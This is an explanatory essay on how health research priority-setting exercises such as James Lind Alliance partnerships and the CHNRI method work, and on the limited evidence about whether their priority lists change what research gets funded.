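# Whether health research priority-setting exercises change what gets funded

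## How health research priorities are set and what following them would mean

A health research priority-setting exercise is a structured process in which a group of people proposes research questions and then ranks them. It usually produces a short list, often a Top 10, which the organisers publish and take to research funders. Two procedures dominate. In the United Kingdom, the James Lind Alliance (JLA), a non-profit initiative that dates from 2004, helps patients, carers and clinicians agree on a list for one condition or care setting. Each exercise is called a Priority Setting Partnership (PSP), and over 150 of them have published a list, as Crocker, Moore and colleagues report in *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom* (2024). In global health, the usual choice is the CHNRI method, named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative, in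 which experts separately score research ideas against set criteria. *Ideometrics* (2025), a survey of methods for ranking ideas, reports more than 200 published CHNRI exercises.

Priority-setting exercises exist because researchers normally decide which questions to study, and funders decide which of the resulting proposals to pay for. Crocker and colleagues point out that these decisions can differ markedly from what patients and the clinicians treating them want to know, and that both groups are then less likely to use the findings. The James Lind Alliance (JLA) adds in its Guidebook (2021) that drug and device companies do essential work, but their priorities may not match those of patients. Counts of registered trials confirm the mismatch. The JLA's stated aim is to change how funders grant money, so it seems fair to judge its priority lists by whether they do.

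### How a JLA partnership reaches its Top 10

A charity, patient group, hospital or university starts a James Lind Alliance (JLA) priority-setting partnership and finds the money for it. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a large public funder, pays for the JLA's small coordinating team but not normally for the partnerships. So the organisation that wants the list of priorities often doesn't hold the research budget, and the one that does hasn't promised to fund anything on the list.

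The partnership first forms a steering group of around a dozen patients, carers and clinicians, which meets about once a month. It hires a JLA Adviser, a self-employed facilitator, to chair the group. The group decides the scope, including whether to cover adults or children and whether to consider causes and diagnosis as well as treatment. Researchers who do not treat patients may sit on the group and advise, but they may not vote on priorities, and drug companies take no part in the priority setting. The JLA reasons that both already have ways to influence the research agenda.

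The next step is a survey to collect questions, typically open for two to three months. The Life after Stroke partnership received 548 questions from 106 people, and the bipolar partnership received 14,398 from 3,285 people. Many submissions are personal histories that contain a question. An information specialist removes whatever falls outside the scope, groups similar submissions and writes one summary question for each group. The JLA allows 20 to 30 days for this work.

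This summarising can turn specific questions into much broader ones. One clinician asked the scoliosis partnership whether hip abduction shorts, worn at night, prevent curvature of the spine in children with cerebral palsy, and a patient asked about an intensive exercise therapy. The partnership combined these and several other submissions into a single question about the best strategies for preventing scoliosis, with physiotherapy, orthotics, alternative treatments, diet and exercise listed in brackets. The clinician had nearly described a trial, but the summary describes a field of research. The JLA accepts this because people who are not researchers must be able to read and rank the questions, and it leaves making them more specific until after the workshop.

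Before ranking the questions, the partnership checks each summary question against existing evidence. A question goes forward if no reliable, up-to-date systematic review (a study that gathers and appraises all the research on a question) addresses it, or if such a review finds the answer still uncertain. The JLA suggests treating a review as current for three years. The check uses reviews, not single trials, though some partnerships also look for studies in progress. A question can therefore reach a Top 10 while a trial addressing it is already recruiting patients.

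The surviving questions, perhaps 40 to 70, go into a second survey, in which patients, carers and clinicians pick their ten most important. The organisers total the patients' and carers' choices separately from the clinicians', turn each set of totals into a ranking, and add the positions together. This gives a few dozen patients as much influence as several hundred clinicians. Sometimes the two groups' choices differ too much for a combined ranking to make sense. In the type 2 diabetes partnership, more than 1,500 people chose from 114 questions at this stage, and patients and professionals differed so widely that the steering group abandoned the combined ranking. It took each group's favourites instead, added one more question, and sent 24 to the final workshop.

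Between 12 and 30 people attend that one-day workshop, having ranked the shortlist at home beforehand. They discuss and rank the questions in small mixed groups, then the facilitators add up the groups' rankings and everyone looks at the result together. Participants then form new small groups and rank the questions again, and the whole room settles the order in a last session. The JLA acknowledges that a different set of people on a different day could produce a different list, so it is hard to read much into the difference between tenth and eleventh place.

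All this takes 12 to 18 months. Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, count eight steps in the recommended process. Six, from forming the steering group to publishing the list, are well established and highly structured. The other two are working with funders and researchers to influence their decisions, and monitoring what happens to the priorities. The JLA added these two late, and they were still less developed when the paper was written, over a decade after the first partnership, on asthma, finished in 2007. The Adviser's role usually shrinks once the Top 10 exists. Follow-through, meaning turning listed items into funded studies and tracking them, falls to the steering group, whose members have other jobs.

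### How the CHNRI method scores an idea

The epidemiologist Igor Rudan led the development of the CHNRI method from 2005, with World Bank funding. Its first users wanted to know which research would do most to reduce deaths among children in poor countries. *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* (Rudan, 2025) describes three difficulties they faced: possible research ideas are endless, nobody knows which will succeed, and people whose favourite idea is not chosen must still accept the result.

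Users begin by writing down the context, which has five standard parts: the population, the disease burden, the geographic limits, the time within which results should arrive, and how much risk is acceptable (one expensive, risky study, say, or several safer ones). They also choose the criteria, of which five are standard: whether research could answer the question, whether the answer would lead to an effective intervention, whether health services could deliver and afford that intervention, the most disease it could remove, and whether it would make health more equal. *Setting Research Priorities To Reduce Global Mortality from Childhood Diarrhoea by 2015* describes the original design, in which funders and policy makers give their views on the context and criteria, technical experts supply and score the ideas, and a wider public may weight the criteria.

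Next, the organisers ask experts for ideas. For *Global research priorities to accelerate programming to improve early childhood development*, a working group of seven emailed 348 researchers and programme specialists, asking each for three to five ideas. Only 74 replied, with 406 proposals. Organisers then merge duplicates, which commonly leaves one or two hundred ideas, and send the list back out for scoring.

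Here the method departs most sharply from the JLA's. The experts never meet. Older consensus methods such as Delphi, in which a panel gives its views over several rounds and sees feedback in between, seemed to Rudan (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, to leave too much room for managers and forceful participants to steer the rest. CHNRI scorers work alone by email, and for every idea and every criterion they answer yes, no or undecided, or leave the box blank if they do not know enough to judge. A yes counts 1, an undecided 0.5 and a no 0. Blanks drop out of the calculation:

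criterion score = 100 × (sum of the coded answers) ÷ (number of informed answers)

overall score = the mean of the criterion scores

Suppose ten experts score one idea, and that their answers fall as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Criterion | Yes | Undecided | No | Blank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8.5 ÷ 10 = 85 |
| Effectiveness | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 ÷ 8 = 75 |
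| Deliverability | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 4 ÷ 10 = 40 |
| Burden reduction | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 5 ÷ 10 = 50 |
| Equity | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6.5 ÷ 10 = 65 |

The overall score is 315 ÷ 5, or 63. Two experts left effectiveness blank. If their blanks had counted as noes, that criterion would have scored 60, and so would the idea as a whole. If the stakeholders give deliverability double weight, the total becomes 355 ÷ 6, or about 59. Organisers can also set a threshold, and a minimum of 50 on deliverability would exclude this idea regardless of its other scores.

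Rudan says the score measures "collective optimism", which seems about right. A score of 63 records how hopeful a particular group of experts felt, often about ideas that they and their colleagues had proposed, rather than a 63% chance of any outcome. Experiments that Rudan reviews suggest that rankings stabilise at about 45 to 55 scorers, but the World Health Organization's first series of exercises, on the main causes of child death, had between 13 and 45. In a British exercise on depression that is hard to treat, the organisers invited 90 people and received scores from 42, some of whom had found the survey by other routes, according to *Setting national research priorities for difficult-to-treat depression in the UK between 2021-2026*.

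The CHNRI method is also meant to do less than the JLA's. In 2016 Rudan called it a common misconception that the results of a CHNRI exercise are instructions to funders on where to put their money. Rudan compared the results to the information investors have about companies on a stock market, which funders read before making their own choices. Garry, Tomlinson and Lohan (2025), in *The potential role of AI in research priority setting exercises*, take a similar view and give the example of a funder who chooses the ninth-ranked idea because it looks feasible and concerns a region the funder cares about. By that standard the funder has used the list properly, but anyone who later counted how many of the top three ideas won grants would record a failure.

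In 2009 the World Health Organization showed representatives of funding bodies its top ten research priorities for each of five causes of child death and asked how likely their agencies were to fund them. Sixteen responded. On a scale from 1 (most likely) to 10 (least likely), the average ranks ranged only from 3.7 to 7.2, which suggests that the funders disagreed with one another. Rudan reports that their views also often differed from those of researchers and other stakeholders. The consultation led to a suggestion that priority-setting exercises treat attractiveness to funders as a separate criterion. That might increase the share of listed ideas that get funded, but partly because the lists would include what funders already wanted to fund, which would make it harder to tell whether the lists influence funding.

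### From a listed priority to a published trial

Neither kind of list can go straight to a grant committee. *Setting up a Priority Setting Partnership*, a short guide from the James Lind Alliance (JLA, 2023), acknowledges that Top 10 items are not usually precise enough for funders to work with immediately. Somebody has to narrow them first, which for a treatment question normally means specifying the population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). The scoliosis item could become a question about whether children with cerebral palsy who wear hip abduction shorts at night develop less spinal curvature by a certain age than children who receive usual care, but it could also become many others. The JLA advises partnerships to narrow the item by going back to the original survey submissions, where patients and clinicians named the treatments and outcomes they had in mind.

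The cystic fibrosis partnership went further, running what was close to a second priority-setting exercise to make the first one usable. After agreeing its Top 10, it took four of the items, ran more surveys and focus groups on them, and drew up eight specific trial questions. It then asked the cystic fibrosis community to rank the eight, and asked patients how likely they would be to join each trial.

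A focused question can reach a funder by two routes. In commissioned funding, the funder specifies the question and advertises for a team to answer it. In researcher-led funding, applicants choose the question and the funder judges their proposal against others. If the staff and committees who decide what to commission adopt an item from a priority list, a study of it becomes likely. In researcher-led funding, researchers must first want to do the study, and reviewers may or may not count a place in a Top 10 in its favour. Staley and colleagues distinguish direct funding of a priority, themed calls that invite proposals within an area, and open calls in which the list serves as a prompt. The NIHR funds both commissioned and researcher-led studies, and has also run a call for applications on JLA priorities.

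The James Lind Alliance (JLA) passes new lists to the NIHR's research programmes, but warns partnerships that the NIHR is unlikely to respond to a list on its own. The NIHR's Health Technology Assessment programme, which pays for large trials of treatments and tests, has described why suggested questions from any source may not progress. Some are too broad, too specific or not feasible to answer. Others may lack a defined standard of care to compare the treatment with, or matter less than questions about other diseases. The programme is also unlikely to fund a question if an overlapping study is already running, which could affect a JLA priority that passed the evidence check while a trial was under way. A national trial of the kind the programme funds typically costs over £1 million, so the programme also wants some reason to expect that the treatment works and that the health service would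 use it.

If the application succeeds, the team receives a grant, gains its approvals and enters the trial in a public registry, usually before the first patient joins. It then recruits, treats and follows up patients, analyses the results and publishes a paper. The JLA gives no figures for the delays, but says it can take many months or years before the NIHR takes a topic forward, and that a study may then take many years to publish. The date of any check on a list therefore matters a great deal, because grants appear first, registry entries somewhat later and papers last. A search for papers three years after a Top 10 came out would probably find very few, even if funders had taken up every item.

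### Uptake, alignment and additional effect

People who claim that a priority list had influence may mean any of three different things, and the evidence for them differs.

Uptake means that research on a listed priority was funded, started or published after the list appeared, whatever the cause. If an asthma partnership ranks breathing exercises fourth and a university wins a grant to test them two years later, that counts as uptake even if the applicants never saw the list. Uptake is the easiest of the three to count, but the count depends heavily on how the priority is worded. Almost any prevention study would match the scoliosis item above, while hardly any would match the question about hip abduction shorts.

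Alignment is how closely the mix of research in a field matches the mix of stated priorities at a given time. If six of ten asthma priorities concern treatments other than drugs, but one in ten current asthma trials tests such a treatment, alignment is poor. Alignment can be good on the day a list is published, before anybody has had time to act on it, and it can improve afterwards for reasons unrelated to the list, such as a drug company shutting down a programme.

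The additional effect is the research that would not have happened without the list. Suppose the asthma charity had no plans to fund work on breathing exercises, read the Top 10, and then called for proposals on the subject. A study funded through that call counts if no other funder would have supported it. The grant in the uptake example may or may not count. If the team had drafted its proposal the year before and added a sentence about the Top 10 to strengthen the case, the list changed the application and perhaps nothing else. Additional research can also be missed, since a researcher abroad can start a project because of a list and never tell the partnership.

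A priority list changes what gets funded only if funding differs from what it would have been without the list. Uptake is necessary for this but not sufficient, since a list with no influence could still have high uptake if the people who wrote it judged well where their field was heading. A rise in alignment is more suggestive, but the priorities and the research may both have shifted for some other reason. Showing that the list had an effect requires a comparison, for instance with similar questions that narrowly missed it.

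Even a real additional effect can be smaller than it looks, because most funders have fixed budgets. If the asthma charity funds the breathing trial instead of a proposal on an unlisted question, it spends more on what patients and clinicians asked for. But if it turns down a proposal on the item ranked sixth, the list has led to a new study without changing how much the charity spends on listed priorities.

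## How seldom priority exercises check what happened next

To tell whether a priority list changed what got funded, someone has to go back to the list a few years later and look for the research. Organisers seldom do this, or at least seldom publish what they find. Two reviews from 2014 give figures for how rare follow-up is. Several later reviews cover other questions, and some of the papers that describe follow-up as rare are repeating the 2014 findings.

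### What the reviews counted

In *How Are Health Research Priorities Set in Low and Middle Income Countries?*, McGregor, Henderson and Kaldor (2014) report the larger count. They searched databases and websites up to March 2014 and found 91 separate exercises. They found some evidence of an implementation or follow-up strategy for 20 of them (22%), and concluded that too little information had been published to judge the exercises' impact.

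The share of exercises that checked for funded studies is probably lower than 22%, though McGregor and colleagues don't say how much lower. The reviewers were looking for a strategy, so an exercise could apparently qualify by describing how its organisers meant to take the list to funders. Most reports expressed optimism that the list would inform research agendas, but few described concrete plans, "let alone attempted to measure" whether the plans had worked.

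However, the reviewers' method was bound to miss some follow-up. Of their 126 reports, 48 covered just 13 exercises, so the other 78 exercises had one report each. That report presumably announced the list, so it couldn't describe what funders did afterwards. The number of exercises per year was also rising and was highest in 2013, so some lists were barely a year old when the search ended. The reviewers also left out articles about priority setting within a single organisation, which probably removed some of the cases where follow-through is easiest, such as a funder ranking questions for its own budget.

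*Health research priority setting in selected high income countries* (Bryant, Sanson-Fisher and colleagues, 2014) provides the second, much smaller count. It covers 11 exercises from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, published between 1990 and March 2012. None had systematically assessed its outcomes or its effect on policy or practice. The reviewers also tried to record whether each exercise had met its own objectives. For nine of them, including the JLA's asthma partnership, the publication did not report this, and for a Canadian series of consultations the answer was unclear. The exception was a new national breast cancer centre in Australia, which had consulted patients and professionals about its own future work and used the results to draft its strategy. The centre could act on its own list, which may explain why its exercise is the only one with a visible outcome, but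 this is a single case.

Three of the 11 used surveys to ask participants whether the priorities reflected the discussions, and the responses were positive. A fourth asked whether participants were satisfied with the process. These are reasonable things to check, but participants can be happy with a list of priorities that nobody funds.

Zero out of 11 is also weak evidence of the overall rate. Bryant and colleagues chose the exercises to show a range of approaches, and they judged impact only from the publication that described each exercise. They acknowledge that they may therefore have missed wider effects. A follow-up study that the organisers published separately would not have changed the count.

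There is no count of how many exercises using the CHNRI method followed up their results. Rudan's 2017 review covers the first 50, published between 2007 and 2016, in which 2,403 people scored 4,282 research ideas. Its tables show the health problem, the setting, the time frame, the population, the use of outside stakeholders and the scoring criteria, but not whether anyone followed up the results. The review says that someone still has to show that CHNRI publications have "at least some impact" on funders and researchers, and it proposes two ways to find out. One is to compare how much research appeared on the chosen priorities before and after each exercise. The other, which it describes as more important, is to interview policy makers at the main funders and ask whether they know of the method or have used its results.

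Rudan's 2025 history of the method credits the World Health Organization's five exercises on child deaths with directing global funding towards priority research. It also reports the 2009 meeting's conclusion that tracking the method's influence on funding decisions would be even harder than getting funders to engage with it. If tracking is that difficult, the claim about directing global funding needs more support than the prominence of the five papers.

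Evidence on JLA exercises is mostly descriptive. Postma (2022) reviewed exercises that involved children and young people, and found that the JLA method was the most common, even though researchers rarely evaluate it. Organisers rarely described plans for implementing their research agendas and reported little about impact. Staley and colleagues interviewed organisers in a rare attempt to fill this gap, and also noted that few studies had looked at how partnerships plan for what follows the Top 10.

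Another review, *Approaches to prioritising research for clinical trial networks* (Morton, Tuffaha and colleagues, 2022), gathered 78 studies and 18 websites to inform guidance for groups that run and fund trials. The reviewers recorded each study's participants, reasons, tools and criteria, among other things, but their list of items does not include what happened to the priorities, which a trial network choosing a method would presumably want to know.

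Several reviews instead grade exercises against a published checklist of good practice, which has nine themes. *A systematic review to identify research priority setting* in Black and minority ethnic health (2021) found that none of 17 exercises satisfied every item, and *Research priority setting in obesity* (2021) found the same for all of its 13. An exercise can fall short for many reasons, so these results don't show that follow-up was missing. In the first review, for instance, 16 of the 17 exercises failed to describe the political environment in which they took place, which was enough to rule out full marks. *Global Insights on the Involvement of Ethnic Minority Populations* (2025), which applied the checklist to 47 studies, found that nine described the political environment. Such items reflect the quality of the reporting and don't show whether a funder acted.

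The numerical evidence that exercises rarely follow up comes largely from 102 exercises, all found in searches that ended by March 2014. *Involving stakeholders in research priority setting* (Grill, 2021) found 731 priority-setting projects across all fields of research, which suggests how much activity those counts leave out. Citations can also make the support look broader than it is. *Approaches, tools and methods used for setting priorities in health research* (Yoshida, 2016) repeats McGregor and colleagues' conclusion that many exercises lack an implementation strategy, and later papers on the lack of evaluation cite Bryant and colleagues. The conclusion is still plausible because reviewers studying different sets of exercises have repeatedly found the same gap, but the 22% shouldn't be taken as a current figure for the field.

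### Why organisers rarely go back

Money and credit probably explain part of this. Organisers set out to produce a list, and once they have one they can publish it, often in a good journal. Of the first 50 CHNRI exercises, ten appeared in *PLoS Medicine* and six in *The Lancet*. A follow-up several years later needs new money and staff time, and may end in a paper reporting that not much happened. Exercises often don't make clear what resources they had even for producing the list. Only three of the 17 exercises in minority ethnic health reported their resources, compared with nine of the 13 on obesity and 27 of the 47 in the 2025 review.

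The organisers of JLA partnerships also often don't hold the research budget, and other exercises have a similar problem. Of the exercises that McGregor and colleagues reviewed, international organisations or collaborations started 46%, and governments in the countries concerned started about a third. Donors took part in only 16%. Even when funders do take part, they may not commit any money. Those at the World Health Organization's 2009 meeting took part on condition of anonymity, and their answers didn't oblige them to fund anything.

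Long time horizons also make checking harder. Of the 50 CHNRI exercises, 37 used a ten-year horizon. Organisers who wanted to check whether health had improved, which is what they had asked experts to predict, would have to wait until most of the original team had moved on.

There is also no agreement on what to measure. The lists in McGregor and colleagues' review contained from 5 to 588 priorities, with a median of 29. One funded study would be a noticeable response to a list of five but almost nothing against a list of 588. About a third of the exercises named broad research areas, which raise the same matching problem as the scoliosis question, and fewer than a quarter produced specific questions.

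Bryant and colleagues suggest that an evaluation could track, among other things, new initiatives in the priority areas, research projects on each question, publications, people trained, and changes in policy. Most of these measure uptake or what followed it. Their list also includes the outputs of initiatives funded as a direct or indirect result of the exercise, which comes closer to measuring additional effect. But they don't explain how an evaluator would show that the exercise led to the funding.

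One group that did check what happened after its exercise ran into nearly all of these difficulties. The Consumers and Communication Group, based in Melbourne, is part of Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews. In 2015 and 2016 it ran a priority-setting exercise to choose five topics for future reviews, surveying 151 people and holding a workshop for 28. *Evaluation of the Cochrane Consumers and Communication Group's systematic review priority-setting project* (Synnot, Tong, Ryan and colleagues, 2020) then assessed how the exercise had gone.

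This group had advantages that most organisers lack. It coordinates the publication of reviews in its field, so it could add the chosen topics to its own programme. It also gave the review teams extra editorial help and found funding for two of the reviews. More than three years later, none of the priority reviews had been published. All had published protocols, which set out a review's methods in advance, but the teams were working largely in unfunded time. The group also knew of no research funder or institute that had adopted the priorities. Reviews should be quicker than trials, so three years looks even less adequate for judging a Top 10.

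Synnot and colleagues mention that Cochrane expected its priority reviews on COVID-19 to take between six weeks and six months, so the delay in the Melbourne reviews wasn't simply due to how long systematic reviews take. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of money or urgency. The COVID-19 reviews were done in an emergency, but the Melbourne reviews were also complex and involved patients and other stakeholders, which takes time. The comparison does suggest that being on a priority list matters less than having people free to do the work.

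The evaluators also had to adapt a framework intended for priority setting in healthcare systems, because they found none designed for evaluating research priority setting and no consensus on the purpose of such evaluations. The framework has ten elements, five about the process and five about outcomes, which they turned into 27 questions. They judged that the project had fully met six elements and partly met four. Uptake, as this reference uses the term, falls mainly under the element on shifting priorities or resources, which the project partly met. An exercise can do well on this framework without producing any finished research on its priorities, which is roughly what happened here.

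Synnot and colleagues would argue that the other outcomes matter. The group changed its editorial policy so that new review proposals had to fit stakeholders' priorities, and it began involving stakeholders in its own reviews. Both changes resulted from the exercise and could affect far more than five topics, yet a count of published reviews would have missed them. But combining them with uptake in one score makes it difficult to compare this exercise with one judged only by grants.

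### Reading the missing reports

McGregor and colleagues found no sign of follow-up in 71 of 91 exercises, but that doesn't show that those 71 lists had no influence. A funder may have read one of them and paid for a study without telling the organisers. The 20 exercises with a follow-up strategy may also have achieved nothing. The figures are consistent with any number of the lists having led to funded research, from none to all 91.

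The follow-ups that do get published could mislead in the other direction. Organisers whose priorities attracted grants have good news to report and a reason to keep records. Suppose 20 out of 100 exercises led to a funded study. If half of those 20 publish a follow-up, but only one in twenty of the other 80 do, there will be 10 reports of success and 4 of failure. The success rate among published reports will be 71%, when the true rate is 20%. Counting every unreported exercise as a failure would give 10%. These numbers are invented, and none of the reviews measured how much success affects the chance of publication, but the difference in reporting doesn't have to be extreme to make the estimate very wrong.

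Who conducts an evaluation can also affect its results. In the Cochrane case, the evaluators belonged to the project and editorial teams and planned the evaluation only after the project had finished, which they warn may have biased the results upwards. They did report an unfavourable finding, that no review was complete. But a team assessing its own work has a lot of room to decide which outcomes count, especially when nobody has agreed on a measure beforehand.

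More systematic reviews would not fix this by themselves. Nasser, Kumbargere Nagraj and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Systematic Reviews of Research Priority Setting?*, argue that conventional review methods, built mainly for clinical and health research, often miss the context of priority-setting exercises and how people took part in them. This matters for follow-up because a charity ranking questions for its own grants and a group of academics publishing general advice have different aims, but a tally counts each as one exercise. Reviewers also can't report results that nobody collected. Bryant and colleagues concluded that, without evaluations, they could not give strong evidence-based advice on which way of setting priorities works best. An organiser can compare a JLA workshop with CHNRI scoring on cost, time and who gets a say, but these reviews offer almost no evidence on which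 is more likely to lead to a funded study.

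## What organisers, researchers and funders say happened

Counts of funded studies can show uptake, but finding out how people used a priority list in their decisions requires asking them. Staley and colleagues interviewed 20 people who between them had knowledge of 25 James Lind Alliance (JLA) partnerships. *More than a Top 10* (Staley and Crowe, 2019) reports the same interviews at greater length, with named cases.

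Thirteen of the interviewees had led a partnership. Of these, eight worked for charities or patient organisations (most of which fund research), four for academic institutions and one for a clinical organisation. The other seven were three patients who had attended a workshop, three researchers who had used a Top 10 without helping to write it, and a manager at a public research funder. The interviews took place by phone in April and May 2019 and lasted 30 to 60 minutes.

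The evaluators chose people to cover a wide range of experience. The JLA's staff and two of its Advisers helped them find organisers, some interviewees suggested others, and the researchers answered a call on Twitter for people who had worked with JLA priorities. A researcher who had read a Top 10 and ignored it therefore had no reason to reply. The evaluators were also looking for examples of success. Both choices probably make the lists look more influential than they usually are.

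### How researchers used a Top 10

Researchers mostly used a Top 10 to strengthen the case for studies they already planned. One was preparing fellowship applications when a new list came out, and cited it in the sections on need and impact because it supported what they wanted to do. Another was already working on the topic that a charity had named as its first interest, and said the list gave them more authority to continue. Staley and colleagues heard no reports of a researcher changing plans to take up a priority, or dropping a topic because it wasn't on a list.

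Such studies count as uptake but not as an additional effect. The finding is more striking because the sample leaned towards people who use the lists, but it rests on only three researchers. Even if one researcher in three changed plans because of a list, three picked at random would all be unaffected about 30% of the time. The organisers also described what they had seen other researchers do, which helps somewhat, but they would probably never hear about a stranger who had switched topics.

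Two accounts in the longer report don't entirely fit the finding. Noémi Roy, a haematologist who led the partnership on rare inherited anaemias, was already interested in quality of life and now cites the list in grant applications on the subject. But Roy was also using the partnership's questions to drive research on fatigue, which patients wanted and few researchers were studying. Roy had spent months running the partnership, unlike researchers who only read its list in a journal. In the other account, the lead of the Lyme disease partnership talked to researchers in Norway and the Netherlands, one of whom decided to adopt the British Top 10 instead of starting a new exercise. According to the lead, some research projects followed. Neither account has enough detail to show whether the same studies would have happened anyway.

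A list can also make a difference without changing anyone's topic. One researcher kept a printed Top 10 on the desk while writing a grant application in a poorly funded area, and said it helped them keep going. Without the list, they might not have finished the application. Citing a priority might also influence a reviewer's decision. The applicants hoped it did, especially with charities, but they had received no feedback on this and couldn't say whether they would have won their grants without it.

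The evaluators had close ties to the JLA, whose method they were studying. Crowe had helped set up the JLA and was responsible for its methodology, and Staley had worked for several partnerships. A senior JLA Adviser sat on the study's advisory group, a JLA manager checked the longer report for inaccuracies, and the interviewees saw a draft and could comment on how it quoted them. The evaluators would presumably have liked to find researchers changing course, so their failure to find any is more credible, and the success stories deserve more caution.

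### Why some lists got further than others

In *Research agendas involving patients*, Pittens, Elberse and colleagues (2014) distinguish two steps at which a priority can be lost. A funder has to include the topic in a funding programme, and then researchers have to take it up. Their study of nine Dutch projects used documents and 54 interviews, an average of six per project, whereas the JLA study had fewer interviewees than partnerships. With documents and several interviewees per project, evaluators can check one person's memory against other evidence. Staley and colleagues mostly couldn't do this, and they acknowledge that they had no systematic data on impact to compare with the interviews.

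The first step was easiest for charities that had led a partnership and had their own research budget. The MS Society, which funds research on multiple sclerosis, built its research strategy around the top few priorities from its 2013 partnership, and its trustees wanted reports on progress. With the NIHR and an American charity as partners, it then put just over £1 million into a trial of the drug simvastatin that cost about £5 million in total. The society's research director, Susan Kohlhaas, said such a large investment would have been very hard to justify if the topic hadn't been a top priority.

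This is probably the clearest claim of an additional effect in the interviews, because Kohlhaas describes what the charity would have struggled to do without the list. But it is one person's recollection, six years after the exercise, of a decision by their own organisation. The trial might have gone ahead anyway with money from elsewhere.

A second trial shows how much work it can take to get a priority funded. The same Top 10 included the question of which early treatment for multiple sclerosis works best. At first one researcher was interested, and wanted help from people with other expertise. The MS Society set up a working group and paid for a literature review, and the group then designed a trial. An application for UK funding failed. The researchers adapted the design for an international trial with American colleagues, and the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, a US funder,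 agreed to pay about $10 million. The charity's effort to find a team and keep it together seems at least as important to this result as the list, though a count of funded priorities would record it as a success for the list.

Public funders had less reason to act. The manager described JLA lists as one source of ideas among several. A call for proposals might combine questions from different sources and then change after comments from reviewers and committee members, and staff wouldn't check the finished call against the JLA's priorities. Some priorities would also cost too much or need a type of study that the organisation doesn't support. A senior manager at a funder told one organiser that it would pay for priorities only if they matched its own and seemed sensible. Another organiser mentioned a Top 10 to a senior member of a funder's staff, who had never seen it even though the organiser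 had already sent it to them twice.

Older partnerships seem to have had more success with the NIHR. They dealt only with treatments and often wrote their priorities as PICO questions. One organiser recalled that this made the questions "instantly fundable", but their partnership also came to the NIHR's attention because it was running just as the NIHR adopted the JLA. The JLA has since widened its scope to include care, diagnosis and causes, so its lists cover more of what patients want to know, but funders may find them harder to use.

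Organisers found that involving funders early, by inviting them to meetings or borrowing their offices, wasn't enough to get their priorities adopted and at best started a relationship. The Cochrane group in Melbourne had included funders in its steering group, survey and workshop, but knew of no funder that had adopted its priorities. Synnot and colleagues didn't interview any funders for the *Evaluation of the Cochrane Consumers and Communication Group's systematic review priority-setting project*. They relied on project documents, feedback forms from 25 of the 28 workshop participants, and the reflections of the group's own editorial staff, so they could have missed a funder that had used the list without telling the group.

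The Melbourne group had adjusted its list to suit what it could do. With the steering group's endorsement, the project team made the final selection itself instead of asking stakeholders to do so. It compared the workshop's topics with the group's existing reviews and applied its own criteria, including whether a review could be finished in reasonable time. Even so, the editors later rejected one of the resulting reviews. The exercise did influence people outside the group. An Australian state health department copied its methods to develop a policy on involving patients, and one steering group member started a priority-setting exercise at work.

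The funding manager thought staff time was better spent after the Top 10 was published, working out with the partnership's leaders what lay behind each question. One funder issued a call on a JLA priority without speaking to anyone from the partnership. According to the organiser, the call was so poorly worded that nobody could write a proposal to answer it. The call went unfunded. In the terms used by Pittens and colleagues, the priority had passed the first step and failed at the second. A funder's records might still show a response to the list in such a case, even though no research came of it.

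A call for research on continence in disabled children turned out better. The topic came from the Childhood Disability partnership of 2014, and the NIHR commissioned a review of the evidence and a survey of health professionals' practice. Chris Morris, the researcher who had led the partnership, worked on an application with a group of parents. They realised that the survey would miss what families were doing for themselves, so the team added families to it. The NIHR funded the project, and two of the parents became co-investigators. It also helped that Morris already knew the partnership from the inside.

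Some calls drew few or weak applications because hardly anyone had the skills or inclination to study the topic. Lyme disease was an extreme case. Patients and clinicians disagree about whether the disease causes symptoms that persist after treatment or that appear in people with negative tests. The partnership had hoped to win clinicians over by involving them, but because of this dispute the patient organisation leading it could recruit only clinicians who had Lyme disease themselves. Some researchers seemed to feel that the exercise shouldn't be happening at all. The partnership published its Top 10 in 2012, but nobody presented the list at a UK professional meeting until five years later. By 2019 no British research had addressed any of the priorities.

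Cellulitis and eczema make a more useful comparison because the same person, the dermatology researcher Kim Thomas, led both partnerships. The Eczema Society supported the eczema list. Cellulitis, a skin infection, affects people with many different conditions and has no charity of its own. Thomas said that the cellulitis partnership lacked enough people "willing to keep it up in the air", and worried about not having done more with funders. This suggests a committed organisation matters more than a capable leader. However, the cellulitis list was only two years old when the interviews took place, and a condition with its own charity probably already has more researchers.

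Organisers generally underestimated the work that follows a Top 10. By then their funding had ended, and steering groups were often exhausted. One organiser thought a list needed somebody to treat it as their own project for at least two years, taking it to conferences and patient events. Another suggested keeping a part-time post for at least six more months. Alongside their full-time jobs, staff from several charities did work together on incontinence, which had come up in several partnerships, and agreed to include it in later calls for proposals.

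Some partnerships wanted attention for a neglected condition more than they wanted grants, and interviewees described benefits such as greater confidence among patients and closer ties between charities. The tinnitus partnership found that there were no clinical guidelines for children, so its contacts wrote some using existing evidence, at almost no cost. Patients may have gained more from these guidelines than from another study. The evaluators deliberately let interviewees define success, which revealed cases like this but also makes it hard to judge any partnership a failure.

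### Deciding whether a study fits a priority

Several charities ask applicants to state on the form which JLA priority, if any, their project addresses. The question makes every applicant aware of the list, and counting the answers is an easy way to monitor uptake. Some interviewees wanted the NIHR to add a tick-box too. Tracking is laborious without one. At one university, a communications officer spent a lot of time searching the web for research related to the university's past partnerships.

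But applicants tick the box themselves, and they want the money. Interviewees worried that researchers would fit a favourite idea under a broad priority and present it as a response to patients, which some called gaming the system. One organiser said their questions were so broad that it was "quite hard to do any research in our areas" without meeting one of them. A diet researcher and a brace designer could both truthfully claim to address the scoliosis question without changing anything they do. A charity could then see its count of relevant applications rise just because applicants had learned what to write.

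Charities tended to say that patients and carers on their review panels would spot weak claims, but they weren't sure how reviewers judged the claims in practice, and none had a fully developed procedure for it. Panel members may never have seen the survey answers behind a priority. Lynn Laidlaw, a patient who reviews grant applications, became more critical of references to the James Lind Alliance (JLA) after taking part in a workshop. Before that, she might have accepted them at face value. Patient reviewers who don't know the JLA process may therefore miss weak claims.

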